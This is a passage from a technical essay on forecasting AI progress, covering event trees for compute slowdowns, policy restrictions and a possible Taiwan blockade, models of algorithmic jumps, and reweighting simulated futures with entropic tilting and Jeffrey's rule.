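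The mean arrival time is 0.7 × 42 + 0.3 × 72 = 51 months, and the chance of arrival by month 48 is 70%. Running the model once with the average growth rate gives an earlier date. After month 12 that average is 85% of normal, so the last 30 months of normal progress take 35.3 months and the goal arrives at month 47.3. This is earlier than the true mean because the time needed is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a slow stretch adds more time than the average rate suggests. The single run also shows the goal arriving before month 48 for certain, when there is a 30% chance that it arrives at month 72.

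The shape of the slump matters as much as its probability:

| Slump (30% chance) | Arrival if it happens | Mean arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Growth halves from month 12, permanently | month 72 | 51 months |
| Growth halves from month 24, permanently | month 60 | 47.4 months |
| Growth halves from month 12 for two years | month 54 | 45.6 months |
| Growth stops from month 12 for two years | month 66 | 49.2 months |

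The chance of arrival by month 48 is 70% in every row, so a forecaster who cares only about that date can ignore these details. In practice, the arrival date within each branch is also uncertain. If the model gave an 85% chance of arrival by month 48 without a slump and 5% with one, the combined chance would be 61%.

The last row is too pessimistic as a picture of a blockade. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a blockade could cut off new supply, but researchers would go on experimenting with the chips they already had. If experimental compute stays constant, the small model's equation for algorithms gives

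$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate when supply stops. Algorithmic progress therefore slows gradually. Starting from the 3.5-fold yearly improvement that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, and taking $\beta = 1$ for illustration, algorithms improve 2.25-fold in the first year and 3.5-fold over two years. Two years without new chips would bring about as much algorithmic progress as one ordinary year.

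### Projections of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out one such branch. They took OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which journalists had reported in 2025, held growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep rising as they had since 2018. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given time, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown begins.

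Those dates are based on the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of one model at about 12 hours, which is less than four doublings short of a month. At the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would reach a month by the middle of 2027. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would then be too late to delay the 50% milestone, though it would still delay longer horizons. The projection also covers only one scenario and doesn't include a probability for it. Its most lasting product may be the accompanying web tool, which projects time horizons from any path of compute spending.

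A slowdown might also come without a crash or a law. Epoch AI argues that growth in a laboratory's stock of compute will slow because larger projects take longer to build. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they would rather expand in steps and see how each one pays off than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step then has to wait for construction:

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
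|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under 30 million dollars | almost none |
| Buy chips | 30 million to 1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | 3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | 30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | 300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over 15 billion dollars' worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. The delay is five years, even though the growth amounts to less than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate. One way to reproduce the figure is to assume that each 2.2-fold expansion must wait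 for the one before. Each expansion then takes a third of a year longer than the last, and the extra waits over five expansions add up to about five years.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI allows that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and its central figure in that passage is eight months, not a year. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. A company can also keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses. The slowdown has not appeared in spending so far, since Epoch AI's 2026 figure for OpenAI is threefold growth a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI started from.

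Investment analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at 416 billion dollars in 2025, 777 billion in 2026 and about 1.1 trillion in 2027, after which the consensus stays between 1.1 and 1.2 trillion until 2030. Level spending would still add to the stock of chips, but by a shrinking percentage each year. Counting from 2024 and ignoring retired equipment, cumulative spending would grow by 77% in 2027, 47% in 2028 and 25% in 2030. Computing power would grow faster than that as chips get cheaper, but its growth would still slow, even without a crash. A modeller who accepts the consensus should include this slowdown in the ordinary branch and model the slump as a further reduction.

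These totals are a loose measure of AI compute. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that they exclude private companies and non-US firms and include some spending unrelated to AI.

### Current probabilities

The LEAP panel is the best source on government restrictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These figures imply that, from 2028 onwards, each year without an earlier restriction has a roughly 16–18% chance of bringing the first one. A model with yearly time steps can use this probability directly.

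The restriction might not affect compute immediately, because a government could block a release without limiting training. The effect would then come later, through lost revenue. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count for the LEAP question, because Anthropic had already released both models. A short delay before release would count, even though the order could have reduced a developer's sales more.

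That order was an export-control directive, and forecasts of export controls are scarcer. In mid-December 2025, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 9% chance of new or expanded US controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights before the end of that year. If that two-week rate held for a full year, the chance would be about 90%. More likely, the forecasters were wary of going close to zero or unsure what would count as an expansion. A modeller shouldn't convert a forecast made just before a question closes into an annual rate.

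There are more forecasts for Taiwan, but they differ. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) stood at 10% for 2028 in November 2025. On a related question, 90 forecasters put the chance of a full blockade at 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks the betting market Polymarket, where the price in late July 2026 implied a 13% chance, on very light trading.

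At about the same time as the Metaculus figures, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd gave only a 1% chance of an invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months. If the 40% chance of a blockade were spread evenly over the years to 2030, each half-year would have about a 6% chance. Both forecasts could be right if most of the danger comes later. American officials seem to think it does. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, Beijing may look more to force if the governing party wins Taiwan's 2028 election. This timing matters a lot for a model, because a blockade in 2029 would leave two more years of chip deliveries than one in 2027.

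Even the direction of the effect is debatable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53% of the experts surveyed thought a US-China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities, perhaps because both governments would invest more. A war could cut the supply of chips while raising the share going to a few state-backed projects, so the modeller needs separate estimates of total supply and of the largest developer's share.

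FutureSearch gave a 13% chance of a pullback in AI capital spending in 2026. Part of that 13% reflects doubt about the question's wording, since one clause, read literally, might count cancelled projects as a pullback even if total spending rose. The chance of an event that would change a model's inputs is therefore lower than 13%. FutureSearch also notes that forecasts of the data centres that large American cloud companies build for themselves had moved by only about 1% despite headlines about cancellations.

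### A fall in share prices and proposals to slow down

Two market falls in late 2026 show how much work it takes to match news to a branch of the tree. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026).

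A fall in share prices can make data centres harder to finance and is evidence of what investors expect, though it does not itself reduce compute. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a lasting slump in compute growth at 15%, and thinks a fall of this size is three times as likely before a slump as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a slump rise from 0.18 to 0.53, and the probability rises to 35%. In the worked example, this moves the mean arrival from 46.5 months to about 52. The factor of three is a judgment, and a forecaster who thinks shares often fall this far without any cut in spending would choose a smaller one.

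The branch date also needs a lag. Companies have already ordered most of the chips and buildings that will come into use over the next year, so a decision today to cut spending would slow compute growth a year or more later. The example therefore starts its slump in month 12. In late 2025, before share prices fell, some LEAP forecasters attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in the revenue that would justify them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

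In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule would delay each generation without changing compute growth. If four generations separate today's models from a goal, the total delay would be at most 8 to 12 months, and less if developers use the wait for other work. The rule has no effect in the small model, because the equation for algorithms does not include AI labour. Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block risky training, which would affect compute directly.

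OpenAI's leaders have suggested agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A modeller would represent each limit as a ceiling on capability. The arrival date of AI above that ceiling would depend on safety research, which none of the compute-based models projects.

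Forecasters have to judge whether any of this will become law. The US president has said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). But a voluntary agreement among developers would not need his support, so the tree should have separate branches for this and for legislation.

### Policy that reacts to capability

The probability of a policy event should not be fixed, as it has been so far, because governments respond to what AI can do. The LEAP forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release. In both arguments, the probability depends on how capable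 AI becomes and how its developers behave.

Accidents also link AI progress to policy. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance by 2035. Some of the experts expected such an event to lead to protective rules. The surveyed experts also thought rapid progress would raise the chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%.

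Ignoring the link between the pace of technical progress and the chance of a restriction can distort a forecast. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, reaching the goal in 30 months, or slow, reaching it in 60. A restriction has a 40% chance of arriving within two years and would delay the goal by 18 months, so the goal is reached by month 36 only if progress is fast and there is no restriction. If the chance of a restriction is the same in both cases, the probability of reaching the goal by month 36 is 50% × 60% = 30%. If the chance is instead 60% in the fast case and 20% in the slow one, the average is still 40%, but the probability of reaching the goal by then falls to 50% × 40% = 20%.

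The modeller can make the chance of a restriction depend on AI progress by recalculating it in each simulated year from the time horizon reached so far. This would require forecasters to estimate how likely a restriction is at several levels of ability. The LEAP forecasts give one set of dates, not separate ones for slow and rapid progress, so for now the modeller has to guess the relationship. Impressive systems could also persuade a government to invest heavily in AI, which would speed up the fast futures further and widen the spread of the forecast.

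### Conditional forecasts and causes

Conditional forecasts can differ even when the condition has no effect on the outcome. Forecasters on a pair of Metaculus questions put the chance that China will invade Taiwan at 10% if it disavows force and 41% if it does not, though only 19 people contributed. A disavowal would not necessarily lower the risk by 31 points, because it may only indicate that the government was already less likely to invade. Suppose a government bent on war invades with a probability of 45% and a cautious one with 5%, whatever either of them announces. If seven in eight governments that would disavow force are cautious, and nine in ten that would not are bent on war, the conditional forecasts are exactly 10% and 41%.

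Modellers can easily confuse conditional forecasts with causal estimates when they use event trees. The formula requires the probability of arrival given that a slump happens, but a modeller who lowers compute growth and leaves everything else alone is estimating what the slump would cause. The two agree only if slumps happen at random. A slump might well happen because AI products had disappointed, and progress would then already have been slower. If the horizon had been doubling every 9 months on that branch instead of every 7, halving its growth rate from month 12 would put arrival in month 96, not 72. To get the conditional forecast right, the modeller has to ask forecasters why the slump would happen and adjust the other inputs on that branch.

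Someone deciding whether to adopt a policy needs an estimate of its causal effect rather than a conditional forecast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the two separately. Respondents forecast the US economy unconditionally, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then estimated how each of six policies would affect growth and employment. Under rapid progress, experts expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Treating the whole fall as AI's effect would roughly double the estimate of that effect.

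### Unlikely branches

Every added event can double the number of branches, and five yes-or-no events make 32. The probability of each final branch is a product of several guesses, so their errors multiply too. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance of a blockade, a 60% chance that a blockade would completely stop chip exports, and a 50% chance that there would then be no replacement supply for two years. The branch in which all three happen has a probability of 3%. If each figure is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true probability is about 10%.

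How much an error in a branch's probability matters depends on the question. If a branch delays the goal by 24 months, raising its probability from 3% to 10% delays the mean arrival date by less than two months, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the trend. But a government that planned for a 3% risk of a chip shortage would face more than three times that risk if the correct figure were 10%. If the goal never arrives on one branch, the mean is meaningless, so the modeller should report the probability of arrival by given dates.

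Omitting branches from a tree can cause larger errors than estimating their probabilities badly. If a tree leaves out ten independent events with a 3% chance each, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them happens. It is better to keep a few branches that make a large difference, group the rest into a single "other interruptions" branch, and ask forecasters for the probability that at least one event in that group happens.

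### Leaving slowdowns out

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which develops the AI Futures Model, decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters consider this more informative than weighing up possible slowdowns. The project's documentation had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for non-technical causes of delay, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had given these little thought, and some had explicitly excluded them.

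There is a good case for keeping technical forecasts separate from forecasts of policy and investment. People who know a lot about AI research may know little about legislatures or credit markets, and a separate technical forecast lets others supply those probabilities. It also makes forecasters easier to compare, because disagreements about politics aren't mixed with disagreements about technology. Governments benefit too, since a minister deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen otherwise, and a forecast that already includes a guess at the minister's decision is of little help. The project has also added a simulation of the leading developer's training run to its model, partly so that users can test policies that reduce compute.

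But readers who want to know when AI will reach a milestone may mistake the fastest feasible date for the expected one, and the two dates move further apart as restrictions become more likely. It is also unclear exactly what the condition excludes. A credit crunch would keep development from going as fast as is technically feasible, but Lifland and colleagues' later update excludes only deliberate slowdowns, so its forecast still covers cases where a credit crunch occurs. If a slowdown that the condition excludes does happen, nobody will be able to score the forecast directly.

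It is also easy to make a mistake when adding the slowdown back in. In the example with fast and slow progress, the chance of reaching the goal by month 36 is 50% if no government would ever impose a restriction. It is 33% if governments could have imposed one but didn't, because they are more likely to hold back when progress is slow. A reader who multiplied the 50% by the 60% chance of no restriction would get 30%, when the correct figure is 20%. To prevent this error, forecasters who publish a date for the fastest feasible course would have to say how likely a slowdown is along that course, not just overall.

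## Using forecasts of algorithmic advances

An event tree can include technical advances alongside laws and market crashes, but forecasts of advances are harder to use. People can usually agree on whether a government has capped training runs, but they are less likely to agree on whether researchers have solved continual learning, an AI's ability to keep learning from experience after training. A cap also specifies its limit, whereas forecasters must estimate the size of a future advance. And measured trends in algorithmic efficiency average over past advances, so projecting the trends forward already allows for some new ones.

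### A smooth rate and a rate with jumps

The simplest representation is a constant rate in OOMs a year. The modeller may be unsure of the rate, but progress within each simulated future follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The alternative combines a smaller smooth rate $r$ with jumps that arrive at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year. If $N$ jumps of sizes $J_1, J_2, \dots$ happen in $T$ years, the total gain in OOMs is

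$$G = rT + \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

If jumps arrive independently at a steady average rate, $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no jump at all is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The mean and variance of the gain are

$$\text{mean} = (r + \lambda\,E[J])\,T, \qquad \text{variance} = \lambda T\,E[J^2]$$

Suppose the smooth part adds 0.3 OOMs a year, and jumps of 1 OOM arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. Over five years the smooth part adds 1.5 OOMs and the jumps add 1 on average. The mean of 2.5 OOMs is the same as for a smooth rate of 0.5 a year, but the outcomes are spread widely:

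| Jumps in five years | Probability | Total gain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 1.5 OOMs | 32-fold |
| one | 37% | 2.5 OOMs | 316-fold |
| two | 18% | 3.5 OOMs | about 3,200-fold |
| three or more | 8% | at least 4.5 OOMs | at least 32,000-fold |

The jumps alone add a standard deviation of 1 OOM. If a milestone needs 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress, the smooth version reaches it after four years, while the version with jumps has a 63% chance of reaching it within five. If it needs 3 OOMs, the smooth version takes six years, and the version with jumps has a 26% chance of reaching it within five.

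Small jumps add little uncertainty. If the same 0.2 OOMs a year came from an average of two 0.1-OOM jumps a year, the standard deviation after five years would be only 0.3 OOMs. How to represent algorithmic advances therefore depends on how much past progress came from a few large ones.

### Evidence on whether progress is smooth

The best-known smooth estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. In their main formula, the effective sizes of a model and its training data grow exponentially with time. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 0.43 OOMs a year. Extrapolating their estimates, they put the total gain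 between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

Because the formula assumes exponential growth, a good fit does not show that progress was smooth. The paper tested for a single change of pace and found a marked difference only around the start of 2017, but the test had little statistical power. Selection can also bias the estimates, because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are (Whitfill, 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). Since the data do not fully record algorithm quality, the method can credit gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI takes Whitfill's criticism seriously and notes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

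Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The researchers also compared the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of accuracy to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute used for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early form of the transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

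These two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold, measured in orders of magnitude. This is strong support for lumpy progress if the extrapolation holds. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI noted that an earlier version of the work extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The 2024 statistical estimate of the transformer's contribution was only 7.2-fold, but its interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7 and, according to the paper, the method was poor at estimating the size of single innovations.

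An advance whose value grows with compute does not behave like the fixed jump in the worked example. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of a modern transformer rises by about 63% a year simply because developers train larger models. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series shows no growth at all. So 0.21 OOMs a year of apparently smooth progress can come from old ideas. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, each extra OOM of compute adds about 0.35 OOMs of efficiency. A modeller could write the size of such a jump as

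$$J(C) = J_0 + 0.35\,\log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

where $J_0$ is its size at the compute level $C_0$ at which developers first use it. In a simulated future where compute stops growing, this part of algorithmic progress stops too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. A leap in algorithms then has a limited effect until developers have accumulated more chips.

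*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability. It estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates for individual model families range from no gain to 50-fold. It also finds weak evidence that progress has accelerated. The ability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, so a new approach may raise the rate of progress instead of producing a one-off jump. However, the same procedure wrongly found an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. The estimated break also came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and would be the obvious explanation.

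The difference between a jump and a change of rate matters more over longer periods. If the rate of progress rises from 0.3 to 0.6 OOMs a year, the extra progress takes more than three years to match a one-time jump of 1 OOM, but it keeps growing after that.

Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) measures the effects of training data and model design separately. They combined public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with a combined gain of 7.9-fold compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate effects. A model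 that adds up the OOMs of separate advances will tend to overstate their joint effect.

| Estimate | What it measures | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 0.43 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain over LSTMs as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 0.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute to reach equal ability across many benchmarks | 0.78 |
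| Patel and Han | Public designs and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 0.20 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including work after the initial training run | 1.0 (80% interval 0.3–1.7) |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han's small models could not benefit from improvements that work only at scale, and many design changes mattered mainly because they let developers train larger models without the process breaking down.

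On balance, the evidence favours a mixture of steady improvement and occasional large advances, but it is too thin to show how often the large ones come. Counting the transformer in 2017, Chinchilla scaling in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024 gives three in the 13 years from 2012, or 0.23 a year. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain (1 OOM) on some benchmarks. With only three events, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.67 a year. The chance of no large advance in five years could then be anywhere from 79% to 3%, even before allowing for the three having been picked with hindsight.

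### Turning a named advance into a jump

Suppose that at the end of 2026 forecasters give a 40% chance that developers will solve continual learning by the end of 2028. If the chance is constant over time, the yearly rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.4)}{2} \approx 0.26$$

which gives a 23% chance by the end of 2027. A named advance can happen only once, so the modeller should draw a single date for it in each simulated future. Over five years the chance that it happens is 72%. A modeller who let it recur at the same rate would add 1.3 continual-learning jumps on average.

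Forecasters must also estimate how large the advance would be if it happened. They can be asked how many times as much training compute a developer would need to match the new system without the advance. The question should specify a compute level, because the answer may grow with scale, and ask for a range. If an advance is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute, entering the average of 1 would hide most of the uncertainty. The modeller then has to lower the smooth rate of progress, because the trend used to estimate it already includes past jumps.

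Adoption also takes time. If developers need a year to build the advance into their best systems, the chance that it affects those systems by the end of 2028 falls from 40% to 23%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the leading developer may keep an innovation secret, so other companies may wait longer. The first developer's date is enough to forecast the best system anywhere, but a forecast of what most companies can build also needs the delay before the method spreads.

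Which ability improves also matters. In the small model of Whitfill and colleagues, 1 OOM of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, which is about one and a half doublings, or only about 200 days of progress at the post-2023 pace. But an AI that learned a company's systems over several months might become far more useful there without doing much better on a self-contained test. If forecasters see a 70% chance that continual learning would lengthen the measured horizon at all, the chance that it does so by the end of 2029, after a year's delay, is 40% × 70% = 28%. They would need to estimate the effect of continual learning on usefulness at work separately.

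### Forecasts of particular advances

Real forecasts rarely supply all of this. In October 2025, a small market on the play-money betting site Manifold, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, put the chance at 40%. Its rules require a conceptual advance that makes language models in general better at learning from context. Gains from scaling alone do not count, and neither does a paper that merely claims a good result. These rules exclude some false alarms, but someone still has to decide what counts as "major", and a qualifying breakthrough could be worth 0.1 OOMs or 2 OOMs. A clearer question would ask whether a model that has worked on one project for a month will complete more of the project's tasks, by a stated margin, than a fresh copy with the same documents.

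Experts disagree about when developers will achieve continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers it a major bottleneck that developers won't overcome within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds that developers pay a whole industry to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if an AI that could learn such things on the job were close. This is reasonable evidence against an imminent breakthrough, though a company might well pay for both approaches while it is unsure which will work.

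Sutskever also thinks the frequency of advances changes over time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and 2026 onward another age of research. A modeller who agreed would raise the rate of jumps from 2026 and perhaps lower the smooth rate.

In September 2025, another Manifold market, *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, put the probability of discontinuous progress around the time AI reaches human level at 77%. This figure can't provide a yearly rate, because the period it covers depends on when human-level AI arrives.

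Forecasters can also overstate the importance of a specific advance by treating it as a required step. In 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gave a 40% chance to new training methods "with no real human analogue" and multiplied this by the chances of other steps. One commenter objected that human-like learning might be enough. If another route had a 50% chance of working when the new methods failed, the step's probability would be 40% + 60% × 50% = 70%, and the final probability would be 1.75 times as high.

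LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked forecasters for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Forecasters who gave low answers made a similar argument, that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs. This supports a low probability only if all the problems need such a breakthrough and AI is unlikely to contribute to one. A modeller would have to ask forecasters about each assumption separately.

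In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its published highlights give dates for AGI but not the answers to that question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they do, it will be by 2039. Multiplying the two medians gives about 20% by 2039. To link that figure to a technical advance, the institute would have to ask for the chance of the advance and for the chance of AGI with and without it. A forecaster who gave continual learning a 60% chance by 2039, and AGI a 30% chance with it and 5% without, would arrive at 20%. One who thought AGI required continual learning could also arrive at 20%, by giving the advance a 40% chance and AGI a 50% chance if it happens. After news of a breakthrough, a model using these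 forecasts would raise the probability of AGI by 2039 to 30% for the first forecaster and 50% for the second.

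## Reweighting a model's simulated futures to match a forecast

Suppose a model produces 1,000 simulated futures, and AI reaches some milestone by 2030 in 400 of them, or 40%. A panel of forecasters puts the chance at 25%. The modeller could change the inputs until the model also gives 25%, but many different changes would do that. Reweighting keeps the simulated futures as they are and changes how much each one counts. If each of the 400 futures that reach the milestone gets a weight of 0.625 and each of the other 600 gets 1.25, the weights still add up to 1,000, and the futures that reach the milestone make up 250 of that, or 25%.

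The new weights also change the model's other forecasts. Suppose the largest training run costs over 10 billion dollars by 2028 in 70% of the futures that reach the milestone and in 30% of the rest. Reweighting then lowers the chance of such a run from 46% to 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

### The smallest change that matches the forecast

Other weights would also give 25%. The modeller could discard 200 of the 400 runs, which leaves 200 out of 800. But the panel gave no reason to discard those runs and keep the other 200. The usual solution is to change the weights as little as possible, and the usual measure of change is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For $N$ runs that started with equal weights, and new weights $w_i$ that average 1, it is

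$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln w_i$$

Relative entropy is zero if every weight is 1 and positive otherwise. It is 0.05 for the weights of 0.625 and 1.25, and 0.22 for discarding 200 runs.

A forecast can also concern an average, such as the expected time horizon at the end of 2027. Let $g_i$ be the value of the quantity in run $i$, and $\bar g$ the outside forecast of its mean. The modeller minimises $K$ subject to

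$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i = 1, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\, g_i = \bar g$$

With a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, $\mu$ and $\gamma$, setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives $\ln w_i + 1 - \mu - \gamma g_i = 0$. So the logarithm of the weight is a straight line in $g_i$, and

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\gamma g_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\gamma g_j}}$$

The modeller then searches for the $\gamma$ that makes the reweighted mean match the forecast. Economists call this method entropic tilting. *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy* (Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman, 2005) introduced it to macroeconomic forecasting.

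*Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* (Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2014) gives an example from the last quarter of 2008. Professional forecasters expected US output to shrink at an annual rate of 2.94% that quarter, while a statistical model that used only quarterly data was slower to reflect the recession. Matching the survey's mean gave each run a weight proportional to $e^{-0.39g}$, where $g$ is growth in per cent, so every extra percentage point of contraction multiplied a run's weight by about 1.5. The resulting forecast had an odd shape, with a lot of probability on the lowest growth rates the model had simulated.

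Krueger and colleagues then also matched the survey's variance, which they estimated from its past errors, and the forecast became bell-shaped. Runs with growth near −4.2%, well below the survey's mean, received the largest weights to make up for how few there were. Output actually shrank at a rate of 6.55%.

### Jeffrey's rule

If the forecast gives the probability of a single event, $g_i$ is 1 in runs where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, so the formula allows only two weights. If the model gives the event $E$ a probability of $p$ and the forecasters give it $q$, the weights are $q/p$ and $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The new probability of anything else, $A$, is

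$$P^*(A) = q\,P(A \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It extends ordinary conditioning, in which someone learns that $E$ has happened and drops every run in which it didn't. Jeffrey thought evidence rarely makes anything certain. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) gives the example of a listener who hears Shakespeare on the radio and decides that the reader is probably Laurence Olivier, not John Gielgud, but can't list the vocal features that point to him.

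Jeffrey's rule assumes that the outside forecast changes only the chance of $E$, and not the probabilities conditional on $E$ or on its absence. Diaconis and Zabell stress that this assumption can't be checked mathematically, so the modeller has to judge whether it holds. If the panel says 25% because it expects a blockade of Taiwan, the futures that miss the milestone should contain fewer chips than the model's 600 runs do. The rule would then give the right chance of the milestone but the wrong forecast of chip supply.

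Diaconis and Zabell also showed that, for one set of mutually exclusive outcomes, Jeffrey's rule minimises relative entropy and several other measures of distance. The choice of measure matters only when targets overlap. Suppose two events are independent with a 50% chance each, and new forecasts raise both to two thirds. Minimising relative entropy gives a 44% chance that both happen, while minimising the largest change in the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes gives 42%. Diaconis and Zabell therefore warn against treating minimum relative entropy as the only correct method, though the choice makes little difference in this example.

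### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a simulation less precise, because its averages depend more heavily on fewer runs. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

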